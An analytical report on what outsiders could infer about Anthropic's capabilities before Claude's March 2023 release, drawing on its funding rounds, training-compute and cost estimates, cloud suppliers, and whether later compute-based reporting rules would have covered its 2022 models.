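# What outsiders could know about Anthropic before it released Claude, 2021 to 2023

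## The company, the dates and what counted as frontier capability

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company based in San Francisco that makes a family of language models called Claude. A language model is a program that predicts text, and chatbots such as Claude and its rival ChatGPT are language models further trained to answer people. Anthropic started work at the beginning of 2021 and released Claude on 14 March 2023. Between those dates the public could not use any of its models, but outsiders could read about them in a stream of papers. The company also announced two funding rounds totaling $704 million and rented computing power. Six days before the release, it disclosed that it had trained a first version of Claude in spring 2022 and held it back.

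The company therefore had Claude, in some form, for most of a year before the public knew of it. How much of this an attentive outsider could have worked out at the time depends partly on what Anthropic let slip and partly on what other companies had by then, because a model's capabilities are "frontier" only relative to those of other models.

### Founding and stated purpose

Seven people from OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that makes the GPT language models, founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei became chief executive and his sister Daniela Amodei president. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its share sale, mentions five other co-founders, who are Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Contrary Research, which profiles private companies for investors, says that Dario Amodei left OpenAI in December 2020 and that 14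 colleagues eventually followed.

Fortune's *Anthropic’s CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* gives the motive for leaving as a wish to build a more trusted model. It was published in September 2023, half a year after Claude came out. In a more specific account quoted by Contrary Research, a founder says the group believed that models keep improving, almost without end, as more computation is put into them, and that scale alone does not give a model good values. Together, these beliefs are a reason to train very large models but not to rush them to market.

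Outsiders had less information in 2021. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' returns. Its purpose appears in a certificate held by the state of Delaware. Willison (2026) reproduces the 2021 wording from a copy that the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman obtained from the state. It says the company would "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI" for humanity's improvement, which could describe almost any AI company. The first funding announcement, of 28 May 2021, was more specific. Anthropic (2021) promised "computationally-intensive research to develop large-scale AI systems" and expected to "concentrate on research in the immediate term". A reader could reasonably infer that the company meant to build big models and had no product coming soon. Anthropic did not say whether "large-scale" meant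 as large as anyone else's.

Anthropic made a much plainer statement on 8 March 2023 in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), which gave safety research on "frontier" systems as a major reason for the company's existence. Anthropic argued that some dangers may arise only in models near human level and that some safety methods work only on large models, so a safety laboratory limited to small ones would miss the problems it most wanted to study.

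### Timeline of the quiet period

The last column gives the date at which outsiders could learn of each event.

| Date | Event | Public from |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI | The same month |
| Beginning of 2021 | The seven founders start Anthropic | May 2021 |
| 28 May 2021 | Series A funding round, $124 million | The same day |
| December 2021 | Papers on a general text assistant and on the inner workings of small language models | The same month |
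| February 2022 | Paper on predictable and surprising abilities in large models | The same month |
| Spring 2022 | Anthropic trains the first version of Claude | 8 March 2023 |
| April 2022 | Paper on training a "helpful and harmless" assistant from human feedback | The same month |
| April 2022 | Series B funding round, $580 million | The same month |
| July 2022 | Paper on whether models know what they know | The same month |
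| August 2022 | OpenAI finishes training GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 |
| November 2022 | Stanford publishes HELM, a comparison of 30 models, one of them Anthropic's | The same month |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | The same day |
| December 2022 | Paper on Constitutional AI, a method of training a model against written principles | The same month |
| February 2023 | Anthropic announces a cloud partnership with Google; the press reports a Google investment of about $300 million | The same month |
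| 14 March 2023 | Anthropic releases Claude; OpenAI releases GPT-4 | The same day |

### How to measure a model from outside

A language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, and its size is usually measured by how many it has. During training, the model processes text in word pieces called tokens and predicts each next one, while the training program repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the predictions. A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues whatever text it receives, which may not be what the user wanted.

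Developers then usually add a second stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare the model's answers, a separate model learns to predict which answers they prefer, and further training pushes the language model towards those. OpenAI describes this order in the system card appended to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). An outsider can therefore infer that a company publishing RLHF results on a model of some size already has the base model.

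Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training, combines model size with the amount of text. The standard approximation is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, show where the 6 comes from. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Working backward to find how each parameter should change costs about twice as much again, so the total is three times two. The sum leaves out a component called attention, which typically accounted for less than a tenth of the total in the models they considered. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens:

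6 × (175 × 10⁹) × (300 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP

Brown and colleagues' own figure is 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which they calculated from a slightly smaller parameter count. A machine doing a million billion operations per second would need about ten years to complete them.

Gopher, a model from Google's sister company DeepMind, is a good check on how far outsiders can trust the formula, because three papers give three different figures for its compute. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's own paper on Gopher, gives 6.31 × 10²³. That figure includes repeated work, because developers often save memory in large training runs by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again, which adds about a third to the compute. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022), also from DeepMind, gives 5.76 × 10²³, and *Emergent Abilities of Large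 Language Models* (2022) gives 5.46 × 10²³. The bare formula, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, gives 5.04 × 10²³. An outsider who knows both inputs should therefore expect an error of perhaps a quarter, which hardly matters when rival models differ by a factor of four or eight. Outsiders have a much bigger problem when a company states the number of parameters but not the number of tokens.

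A training run's compute can also be converted into chips and time. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (April 2021), from a team led by the chip maker Nvidia, does this by dividing the number of operations by the number of chips and by the speed each chip actually sustains. It counts 8 operations per parameter per token because some of the work is repeated. It estimates that training GPT-3 would take about 34 days on 1,024 of Nvidia's A100 chips, each sustaining 140 trillion operations a second. Anyone who knew how many chips Anthropic was renting could have done the same calculation.

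### The frontier by date

The largest training runs grew quickly during the quiet period. The figures in the table come from each model's own paper where possible, and otherwise from a later paper or Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models.

| Model and maker | Made public | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Basis for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.14 × 10²³ | Brown and colleagues |
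| Megatron-Turing NLG, Microsoft and Nvidia | October 2021 | 530 billion | 270 billion | 8.6 × 10²³ | Epoch AI |
| Gopher, DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.76 × 10²³ (6.31 × 10²³ with repeated work) | Hoffmann and colleagues; *Scaling Language Models* |
| Chinchilla, DeepMind | March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | About the same as Gopher | Hoffmann and colleagues |
| PaLM, Google | April 2022 | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.53 × 10²⁴ | *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* |
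| GPT-4, OpenAI | March 2023 | Withheld | Withheld | 2.1 × 10²⁵ (estimate) | Epoch AI |

PaLM took about eight times the compute of GPT-3, and GPT-4 took about eight times the compute of PaLM, if the estimate is right. The 1,024 chips that could train GPT-3 in five weeks would have needed about nine months for PaLM and about six years for GPT-4. The GPT-4 figure in the table is less certain than the others because OpenAI disclosed neither input to the formula. In a footnote to *Core views*, written before GPT-4 came out, Anthropic guessed that the best models of 2023 used about 50 times the compute of GPT-3, or 1.6 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. That is the same order of magnitude as the GPT-4 estimate, though both numbers are guesses.

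Chinchilla beat every earlier model in the table despite having the fewest parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues had trained over 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text to find the best way to use a fixed amount of compute. They found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, whereas earlier work had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. To test their finding, they trained Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, over seven points better than Gopher.

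After March 2022, a parameter count on its own was a poor guide to how good a model was. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates the rule of thumb from this work as about 20 tokens per parameter, whereas GPT-3 and Gopher used between one and two. With that ratio in the formula, the best use of GPT-3's compute would be to train a model of about 51 billion parameters on about a trillion tokens. An outsider who concluded that a company working with 50 billion parameters was well behind GPT-3 could have been quite wrong.

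The dates in the table are also misleading because they are publication dates. DeepMind trained Gopher in November and December 2020, before Anthropic existed, and published it a year later. In February 2021, *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* called GPT-3 one of the largest "publicly-disclosed" language models. The qualifier was apt, because DeepMind had already trained Gopher, which had 60% more parameters than GPT-3.

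GPT-4 is the more important case. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023 (*One Small Step for Generative AI, One Giant Leap for AGI*, 2023), the same day Anthropic opened Claude to wider use (*Introducing Claude*, 2023). In between, the public got ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists MMLU scores of 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 86.4% for GPT-4. The GPT-4 score is for the base model, so refinement after August does not explain it. For half a year, the best model outsiders could test was some way short of the best model in existence, and they could not measure the gap.

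This report therefore needs two standards. The public state of the art is the best model that people outside its maker could use or test at a given date. A company has frontier capability if it has a model about as able as the best that any company had at that date, released or not. Both standards differ somewhat from the definition in Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, which counts a model as frontier if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. That definition is easy to apply to released models, but it ranks them by compute instead of ability, and it can't be applied to unreleased models because they have no release date.

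### Three questions

The question of whether Anthropic had a frontier model combines three others: whether it could afford to train one, whether it had trained one, and whether the model it trained matched the best models of the time.

Funding, computing contracts and headcount help show whether the company could afford such a model. They limit what it could build, but the same $100 million could go to one enormous training run or to salaries and many small experiments. This evidence is therefore more useful for ruling out a frontier model than for confirming one. If Anthropic plainly could not have paid for a run the size of PaLM, and nobody was lending it the chips, there would be little reason to ask the other two questions.

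Outsiders had to judge whether Anthropic had trained a frontier model mainly from what it published. A paper that reports experiments on a model of a stated size is strong evidence that the model exists, though the paper may come out late, as with Gopher. The lack of such a paper is much weaker evidence that there is no model. Anthropic said in March 2023 that it generally did not publish research aimed at making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress across the field. It never promised that the largest model in its papers was the largest it had, so outsiders who believed this were making an assumption.

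Whether Anthropic's model matched the best of its date is the hardest of the three questions to answer, and money and model size are not enough evidence. Megatron-Turing NLG had more parameters than any other model of its type when it appeared and used more compute than Chinchilla, but Chinchilla outperformed it. Answering the question requires scores for Anthropic's model and its best rivals on the same tests under the same conditions. A good result would also answer the other two questions, since a company cannot match the frontier with a model it never trained. But the comparison can only include rivals that somebody is able to test, and it goes out of date fast. A model equal to PaLM was at the frontier in May 2022 and behind it by September, and no outsider could have confirmed the change until March 2023.

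## What the funding rounds showed

Anthropic announced its existence and its first $124 million on 28 May 2021. That was many times the cost of training GPT-3, so outsiders could immediately conclude that the company could afford to train a frontier model. Later announcements and leaks helped show how much more it could afford and when it had received its money, though outsiders learned the most important of those dates only in 2024.

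### The Series A round, May 2021

A Series A is usually a young company's first large sale of shares to outside investors. Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn led this one. Anthropic named the other main investors as James McClave, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. The company said it would spend the money on "computationally-intensive research" and on "building prototypes" of reliable and steerable systems, so its plan went beyond theory to building working systems, though not necessarily products.

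The announcement contained no valuation. Forge, a marketplace for shares in private companies, has since estimated one from the certificates of incorporation that companies file. *Anthropic IPO* gives a price of $2.57 a share and a valuation of $623 million after the investment, which means the investors bought about a fifth of the company.

Reporters focused on the size of the round and the break with OpenAI. The Financial Times headlined its story *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism* (Waters and Kruppa, 2021). Tech Brew's *Ex-OpenAI employees create Anthropic, an AI safety and research startup* (2021) put the round at 6.5 times the average Series A, which would make the average about $19 million, and complained of having few details of the company's plans. TechCrunch's *Anthropic is the new AI research outfit from OpenAI’s Dario Amodei* (2021) said the team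 would stay "heads-down" on making large models easier to understand and control.

The best clue to how Anthropic would spend the money was a job listing quoted in the trade publication AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021). In the listing, the company said it worked as one team on "just a few large-scale research efforts" rather than on smaller puzzles.

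### The cost of a training run

The formula for training compute gives a rough price for any model whose size and training text are known. Nvidia's A100, a standard chip for AI training in 2021 and 2022, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations a second. No training run keeps its chips fully busy. At 40% of peak, one chip does this much in an hour:

312 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 ≈ 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

PaLM's 2.53 × 10²⁴ operations would therefore take about 5.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $11 million. The table shows the same calculation for other runs and prices.

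| Training run | Chip-hours | At $1 an hour | At $2 an hour | At $4 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (3.14 × 10²³ FLOP) | 0.7 million | $0.7 million | $1.4 million | $2.8 million |
| Gopher (5.76 × 10²³ FLOP) | 1.3 million | $1.3 million | $2.6 million | $5.1 million |
| PaLM (2.53 × 10²⁴ FLOP) | 5.6 million | $5.6 million | $11 million | $23 million |
| About GPT-4's estimated size (2 × 10²⁵ FLOP) | 45 million | $45 million | $89 million | $178 million |

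The $2 price is plausible for a large customer but not for a casual one. Amazon's list price for a machine with eight A100s was about $33 an hour, or roughly $4 a chip. Customers who committed for a year paid about $2.40 a chip, and those who committed for three years paid about $1.45.

The assumed 40% of peak speed is slightly high. The Nvidia-led team assumed 45% when it estimated GPT-3's training time, but that figure included repeated calculations. Without them, each GPU's useful speed is 105 trillion operations per second, or 34% of peak, which raises every cost in the table by about a fifth. At 20% of peak, the costs would be double those in the table.

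A developer also has to pay for failed runs, smaller experiments and staff. Suppose that the failed runs and experiments use twice as much computing as the final run, making the total three times the figure in the table, and that each of 40 employees, about the number Anthropic had in April 2022, costs $500,000 a year including overheads. These are guesses, but not low ones. A year-long effort to build a PaLM-scale model would then cost $54 million with chips at $2 an hour and $88 million with chips at $4. The Series A was large enough to cover either amount. An effort on the scale of GPT-4 would cost $287 million or $554 million at the same chip prices, both more than the Series A raised.

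In May 2021, an outsider could have combined GPT-3's published compute with the Nvidia team's paper and calculated that Anthropic had raised enough to rent the chips for training GPT-3 almost 90 times. The founders included people who had built GPT-3, so they were unlikely to need many attempts. Nobody outside could have completed the whole table then, because PaLM and GPT-4 did not exist and Gopher was still secret.

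The company had raised so much money that its funding was poor evidence of what it had done. Under the same guesses about staff and experiments, and with chips at $2 an hour, the Series A could have paid for a training run of up to about 25 times GPT-3's compute.

### The Series B round, April 2022

Eleven months later, on 29 April 2022, Anthropic announced another $580 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research invested again, and Anthropic also named two of Bankman-Fried's colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, as investors. The company said it would use the money to build "large-scale experimental infrastructure" for studying the safety of computationally intensive models.

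"Infrastructure" could mean rented chips, the software to run them or both, and "experimental" suggests it was not meant for a product. But Dario Amodei added in the same announcement that the company was "gradually assembling the pieces needed to make usable, integrated AI systems". In hindsight this is the announcement's most revealing phrase, because Anthropic trained the first Claude that spring. At the time, readers could easily have taken it for the usual optimism of a chief executive who had just raised money.

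The press mostly understood the round as money for explaining AI, not for building it. Weights & Biases, which makes software for machine-learning engineers, headed its note *Machine Learning Explainability Firm Anthropic Attracts $580M Investment*. A month later Hans (2022) asked the same thing in the title of an article for a trade site, *$580M to Anyone Who Can Understand What Happens Inside Our Favorite AIs?*

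SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022) highlighted Anthropic's work on scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve as they grow. It explained the need for hardware with the right comparison, the supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips that Microsoft hosted for OpenAI.

If the guesses about staff and experiments are roughly right, Anthropic's total of $704 million could now pay for a GPT-4-scale effort even with chips at $4 an hour, unless they ran at only 20% of peak, which would push the bill past $1 billion. Except in that case, Anthropic could afford to build any model that existed in 2022, public or secret.

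### What the backers led observers to expect

The investor lists were odd for a technology company. TechCrunch's *Anthropic’s quest for better, more explainable AI attracts $580M* (2022) reported that none of the usual deep-technology investors had joined the second round. It said they were absent because Anthropic "isn't aiming to turn a profit", which venture capital firms would not accept.

Several of the backers had other reasons to invest. Semafor's *Why hot AI startup Anthropic wanted a lower valuation* describes the Center for Emerging Risk Research as an organization that tries to reduce the dangers of AI and is led by members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good using evidence and calculation. Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried belonged to the same movement. Tallinn had devoted much of his giving to preventing human extinction. Outsiders could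 reasonably see these backers as donors, even though they were buying shares, and expect Anthropic to be the kind of institute donors usually support, which publishes papers, uses modest computing power and has no product.

Anthropic had already contradicted most of this inference. In 2021, TechCrunch had quoted the company as foreseeing "many opportunities for our work to create value commercially". AI Business had pointed out that the company was for-profit and only had to tell stockholders every other year how it was serving the public, with no outside audit. The expectation of modest computers conflicted with Dario Amodei's description of the founders' idea as a bet on "scaling plus safety". He said this in a recorded conversation in March 2022, eight weeks before much of the press described Anthropic as an explainability firm. He also called scaling a big part of the path to artificial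 general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. The researcher Andy Matuschak transcribed these remarks in his notes on the company, *Anthropic AI*.

Some people who fear advanced AI still want to work on it. *Why Sam Bankman-Fried's FTX debacle is roiling A.I. research* (Kahn, 2022) observed that effective altruism had led its adherents both to study the dangers of very powerful AI and to try to build it. A safety-minded investor who accepted Anthropic's argument that some dangers appear only in large models would want the company to train large models.

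The backers' motives should have changed how outsiders read the absence of a product. A startup that depends on venture capital is under pressure to show customers something, so if it releases nothing for two years, it may well have nothing. Anthropic's investors were more likely to tolerate leaving a finished model unreleased, and some may have preferred it. The absence of a product was therefore weaker evidence of a lack of progress at Anthropic than it would have been at a conventional startup.

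### Other companies with enough money

Being able to afford a frontier model did little to distinguish Anthropic if every language-model startup of the time could afford one. Three other startups make a fair comparison. Cohere, in Toronto, and AI21 Labs, in Tel Aviv, sold access to language models they had trained themselves. Adept, in San Francisco, had only just started work on a model that could operate software for its user. The table below shows the total funding each company had announced by the end of 2022, and its last two columns compare that total with the cost of renting chips at $2 an hour.

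| Company | Main rounds announced, 2021–22 | Total raised | PaLM-scale run as share of total | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP run as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $124 million (May 2021), $580 million (April 2022) | $704 million | 2% | 13% |
| Cohere | $40 million (September 2021), $125 million (February 2022) | About $170 million | 7% | 52% |
| AI21 Labs | $64 million (July 2022) | About $119 million | 9% | 75% |
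| Adept | $65 million (April 2022) | $65 million | 17% | 137% |

All four companies in the table could have afforded to rent the chips needed to train PaLM. They could also have afforded the fuller estimate of $54 million, which includes staff and failed runs, though Adept would have had almost nothing left. Apart from Anthropic, none of them announced a model on PaLM's scale in 2022. Using funding to identify companies with frontier capability at that level would have given the wrong answer for three of the four, or for all four if Anthropic had turned out to have no such model either.

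A company also didn't need a big funding round to build a large model. AI21 had raised less than half of its eventual $119 million when it released Jurassic-1 in August 2021. The model had 178 billion parameters, slightly more than GPT-3. An outsider watching only for rounds of $100 million or more would have missed AI21.

With $580 million, Anthropic was the only one of the four startups in April 2022 that could have paid for the next generation of models with its own money, since a full GPT-4-scale effort cost $287 million or more. The funding did not show that Anthropic was attempting one, and OpenAI, its main rival, still had far more to spend. Microsoft had put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and, as Mollman (2023) reported in *Google is investing $300M in an OpenAI challenger*, quietly added $2 billion in 2021. A comparison based only on announced funding would have missed two-thirds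 of Microsoft's money in OpenAI.

### The FTX collapse, November 2022

FTX and Alameda Research, a trading firm that Bankman-Fried also owned, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Four days later, Kahn reminded readers that Bankman-Fried had led Anthropic's second round. Kahn described the company as interested in building powerful models and keeping them under control, which was more accurate than most of the April coverage. Kahn also listed Anthropic among "cutting edge" laboratories with OpenAI and DeepMind, but the fourth name on the list was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small organization known for theoretical work. The list is therefore not evidence that the press knew of a frontier model at Anthropic.

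The size of FTX's stake in Anthropic became public after FTX collapsed. *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, a newsletter article from December 2022, summarized a New York Times count of the money FTX had given or promised to AI groups. The total was more than $530 million for over 70 organizations, and $500 million of it had gone to Anthropic. Outsiders had known since April that Bankman-Fried led Anthropic's $580 million round, but not how much he had put in. He and his companies had supplied 86% of that round and 71% of all the funding Anthropic had announced.

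The newsletter warned that recipients might have to return much of the money, which gave outsiders reason to doubt whether Anthropic could pay for another large training run. That doubt faded as the bankruptcy managers came to treat the shares as an asset to sell. When they asked a court in 2024 for permission to sell the stake, it was 7.84% of the company and worth about $1.4 billion.

That request also disclosed that an FTX subsidiary called Clifton Bay had paid the $500 million in October 2021, according to Unchained, a cryptocurrency news site. The Block's *FTX seeks permission to speedily sell 8% stake in Anthropic* gives the same month. Clifton Bay was previously called Alameda Research Ventures, according to Clifton Bay Investments' *Purchase and Sale Agreement* (2024). Both news reports rely on the same court motion, so they count as one piece of evidence, but the seller of the shares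 had good reason to get the date right.

If the date is correct, Anthropic had most of its Series B money six months before it announced the round. In the winter of 2021–22, an outsider who added up the announced rounds would have counted $124 million, when the company had raised about $624 million. A GPT-4-scale effort would have seemed too expensive for Anthropic, although the company could afford one. The error also distorted how people understood the April announcement. TechCrunch supposed that promising early results had persuaded Bankman-Fried to invest, but Anthropic published its first papers in December 2021, two months after the payment. Readers who assumed that the $580 million would pay for future models could not have known that the company had held most of it since before it trained the first Claude.

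### Google's investment, reported in February 2023

Google's investment stayed secret for a shorter time. On 3 February 2023 the Financial Times reported, in *Google invests $300mn in artificial intelligence start-up*, that Google had taken a stake of about 10% in Anthropic in late 2022. By then Anthropic was already letting a limited group test Claude, so the report came too late to be an early warning.

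The reported numbers conflict. A 10% stake for $300 million implies a company worth $3 billion, while Mollman cited a New York Times figure of roughly $5 billion. Forge estimates the whole Series B at $981.5 million, at $11.23 a share and a valuation of $4.02 billion. It dates the round to 3 February 2023 and includes Google's venture arm among the investors. The total is about $400 million more than Anthropic had announced in April 2022, and $400 million is almost exactly 10% of $4.02 billion. Google may therefore have invested closer to $400 million than $300 million, which could explain the conflict, though Forge's figures are estimates.

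| Date | Total an outsider could count | Total according to later accounts |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | $124 million | $124 million |
| November 2021 | $124 million | About $624 million |
| May 2022 | $704 million | $704 million |
| January 2023 | $704 million | $1.0 billion to $1.1 billion |
| February 2023 | About $1.0 billion | $1.0 billion to $1.1 billion |

The Google deal was still better evidence about training than either of the announced rounds, because Anthropic had to spend the money on Google's cloud computing, and a company planning only small experiments would have had little reason to accept $300 million on that condition. At $2 per chip-hour, $300 million rents 150 million hours on A100s, enough for about 6.7 × 10²⁵ operations, or three training runs of GPT-4's estimated size. The deal may have added less computing than that, since a company that would have spent heavily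 on computing anyway can move the cash it saves to something else, as one reader pointed out in an online discussion of the Financial Times report.

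## Where Anthropic's computing power came from and who could see it

Since 2021, Anthropic had been a customer of cloud companies, which own data centers and rent out the computers in them over the internet. It used at least two, Google and Amazon. Google announced its role as a supplier in February 2023, in connection with its investment in Anthropic, less than six weeks before the release of Claude. Amazon first said that Anthropic had been its customer since 2021 six months after the release.

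### What the suppliers announced

On 3 February 2023, Google Cloud (2023) announced a "new partnership" that made it Anthropic's preferred cloud provider. Google planned to build large clusters of GPUs (graphics chips such as Nvidia's A100) and TPUs (chips Google designs itself), which Anthropic would use to train its models. Anthropic (2023) said the same day that the deal would support a "next phase" in which more people would get to use its systems.

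Google's announcement contained two hints that the companies were already working together, though most readers would have concluded that they were just starting. Google said that Anthropic would "continue" its research on Google's infrastructure, but this could simply mean that the research would go on in a new place. Google also said that Claude already ran on Google Cloud, which was a stronger hint. This still did not show where Anthropic had trained Claude, because a company can train a model on one supplier's machines and run it for users on another's.

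Nine months later, Google Cloud's *Google Announces Expansion of AI Partnership with Anthropic* (2023) dated the companies' close relationship to Anthropic's founding in 2021. It also said Anthropic had built one of the industry's largest clusters on Google Kubernetes Engine, a service that spreads work across many machines. This is weak evidence of big training runs in 2022, because Google was describing the cluster in November 2023, and the size of such a cluster usually means the number of machines in it, which may or may not hold AI chips.

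In a September 2023 press release, Amazon said that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic and that its cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), would become Anthropic's primary cloud provider. Well down the page, Amazon disclosed that Anthropic had been "an AWS customer since 2021".

| Public from | What became public | What it showed about 2021 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 February 2023 | Google is Anthropic's preferred cloud provider, and Claude runs on its machines | Very little, since Google called the partnership new |
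| April 2023 | Anthropic supports Bedrock, an Amazon service that gives customers access to AI models | Nothing |
| September 2023 | Anthropic has been an AWS customer since 2021 | The name of one supplier, but no amounts |
| November 2023 | Google and Anthropic have worked closely since 2021 | The name of another supplier, but no amounts |

Both statements about 2021 come from press releases announcing bigger deals, where a supplier has good reason to make the relationship look long. A company could be a "customer since 2021" whether it rented thousands of chips or only stored some files. Neither Google nor Amazon said how many chips Anthropic had rented in those years, or whose machines had trained the first Claude in spring 2022.

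The most likely places to find an earlier clue were an engineer's conference talk, a founder's interview or a paper's acknowledgements. Researchers often thank an organization that gives them free computing, but they have less reason to thank one they pay. A talk that mentioned Kubernetes would not have identified the supplier, because every large cloud company offers it. An outsider who learned the supplier's name would still not have known how much computing Anthropic rented, which was more useful to know.

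### Why rented computing is hard to see

A laboratory that builds its own data center leaves records with many other organizations. It needs a site, permission to build there, and an electricity connection, which for a large site can take years to negotiate with the power company. It will probably want backup diesel generators, which may need an environmental permit. It also has to buy thousands of chips, most of which come from factories in Asia and pass through customs. Some of these records are public, and local reporters read them.

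A cloud company has already put up the buildings, connected the power and bought the chips for thousands of customers, all in its own name, so the records of that work don't name the customers. A new customer signs a contract, logs in and starts work. The main new record is an invoice that only the two companies see.

The runs were also small compared with the data centers that could have hosted them. Judging by the model sizes in Anthropic's early papers and the likely amount of text, training probably took roughly 1–3 × 10²³ FLOP. At 40% of an A100's peak speed, the upper figure takes about 670,000 chip-hours, or 27 days on 1,024 chips, and costs about $1.3 million at $2 per chip-hour. A machine with eight A100s draws up to about 6.5 kilowatts, so the 128 machines needed would draw up to about 0.8 megawatts before cooling. A large data center can draw tens of megawatts, so an outsider watching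 its power supply could not have picked out the run.

Financial reports would not have helped outsiders, because Anthropic was a private company that did not have to publish accounts, and cloud companies report their revenue in totals that cover all customers. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You puts the company's spending on computing and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. The 2023 figure is more than 300 times the cost of the month-long run.

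The cloud company can see much more than anyone else outside the laboratory. It knows who is paying, which chips they have rented, how many, for how long, and how the machines are connected. It can also measure the power the machines draw and the data moving between them. A big training run is recognizable because hundreds or thousands of chips work near full load for weeks and constantly exchange data as they adjust the same model. Many small experiments can use the same number of chip-hours without producing that pattern.

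The supplier can also work out the most computing a customer could have done. For 1,024 A100s rented for 27 days, the ceiling is

1,024 × (312 × 10¹²) × (27 × 86,400) ≈ 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP

if every chip runs at its peak speed for all 86,400 seconds of each day. The true figure would be well below that, about 3 × 10²³ at 40% of peak. The supplier could narrow the range by checking how busy the chips were.

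A cloud company could know that a customer had trained a large model, but would find it much harder to learn how good the model was. The parameters, training text and test scores are in the customer's files, and contracts and encryption normally keep the supplier's staff out of them. With two suppliers, Anthropic could also have split its work so that neither saw all of it, though neither supplier has said how the work was divided.

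Google was both a supplier and a rival. It published PaLM in April 2022, around the time Anthropic was training the first Claude. If Anthropic was using Google's machines for this, some people in Google's cloud business could have noticed a startup running very large jobs months before Google bought its stake. The announcements contain no evidence that anyone at Google used billing records to follow a competitor, and a cloud company that did so would soon lose customers.

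### Whether later reporting rules would have exposed the 2022 models

Since 2023, governments have tried to get some of this information by setting reporting thresholds. A developer that uses more training compute than the threshold must notify a government or meet other duties. The table compares three of these thresholds with the 1–3 × 10²³ FLOP implied by Anthropic's early papers.

| Rule | Threshold (FLOP) | Threshold as a multiple of Anthropic's runs | Status in December 2026 |
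|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order on AI, October 2023 | 10²⁶ | 330 to 1,000 | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10²⁵ | 33 to 100 | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53, September 2025 | 10²⁶ | 330 to 1,000 | In force since January 2026 |

None of them would have covered these models, and the margins are too wide for errors in the compute estimate to matter. The first Claude may have been larger than any model in the papers, but its training can't have used close to 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of that size on A100s would have cost about $445 million, slightly more than Josh You's figure for everything Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2023.

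Anthropic's funding could have covered a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, which would have cost about $45 million in chip rental. But the run would have required 10,000 A100s for about three months, or 1,024 of them for two and a half years. It would have used about four times as much computing as Google used for PaLM.

The American order required companies to report large computing clusters as well as large models, but only clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. That is the combined peak speed of about 320,000 A100s, and a cluster of 1,024 reaches 0.3% of it. The order also set a much lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA than for other models. Anthropic's runs were about that size or larger, but its models were trained on text, so this threshold didn't apply to them.

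One part of the order told the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. Anthropic was an American customer, so the rule would not have required Google or Amazon to report it.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines also use the figure of 10²³, treating a model that can generate text as "general-purpose" if its training compute exceeds that amount. Anthropic's 2022 models would probably qualify. Anthropic would then have to keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training text, which would have told outsiders a good deal. But those duties apply only to models put on the European market, and the Act's definition leaves out models used only for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The rules would most likely not have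 covered a finished model that Anthropic was holding back.

SB 53 deals more directly with unreleased models, requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. A developer counts as large only if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. Anthropic had no public product in 2022 and would have met neither the revenue threshold nor the compute threshold.

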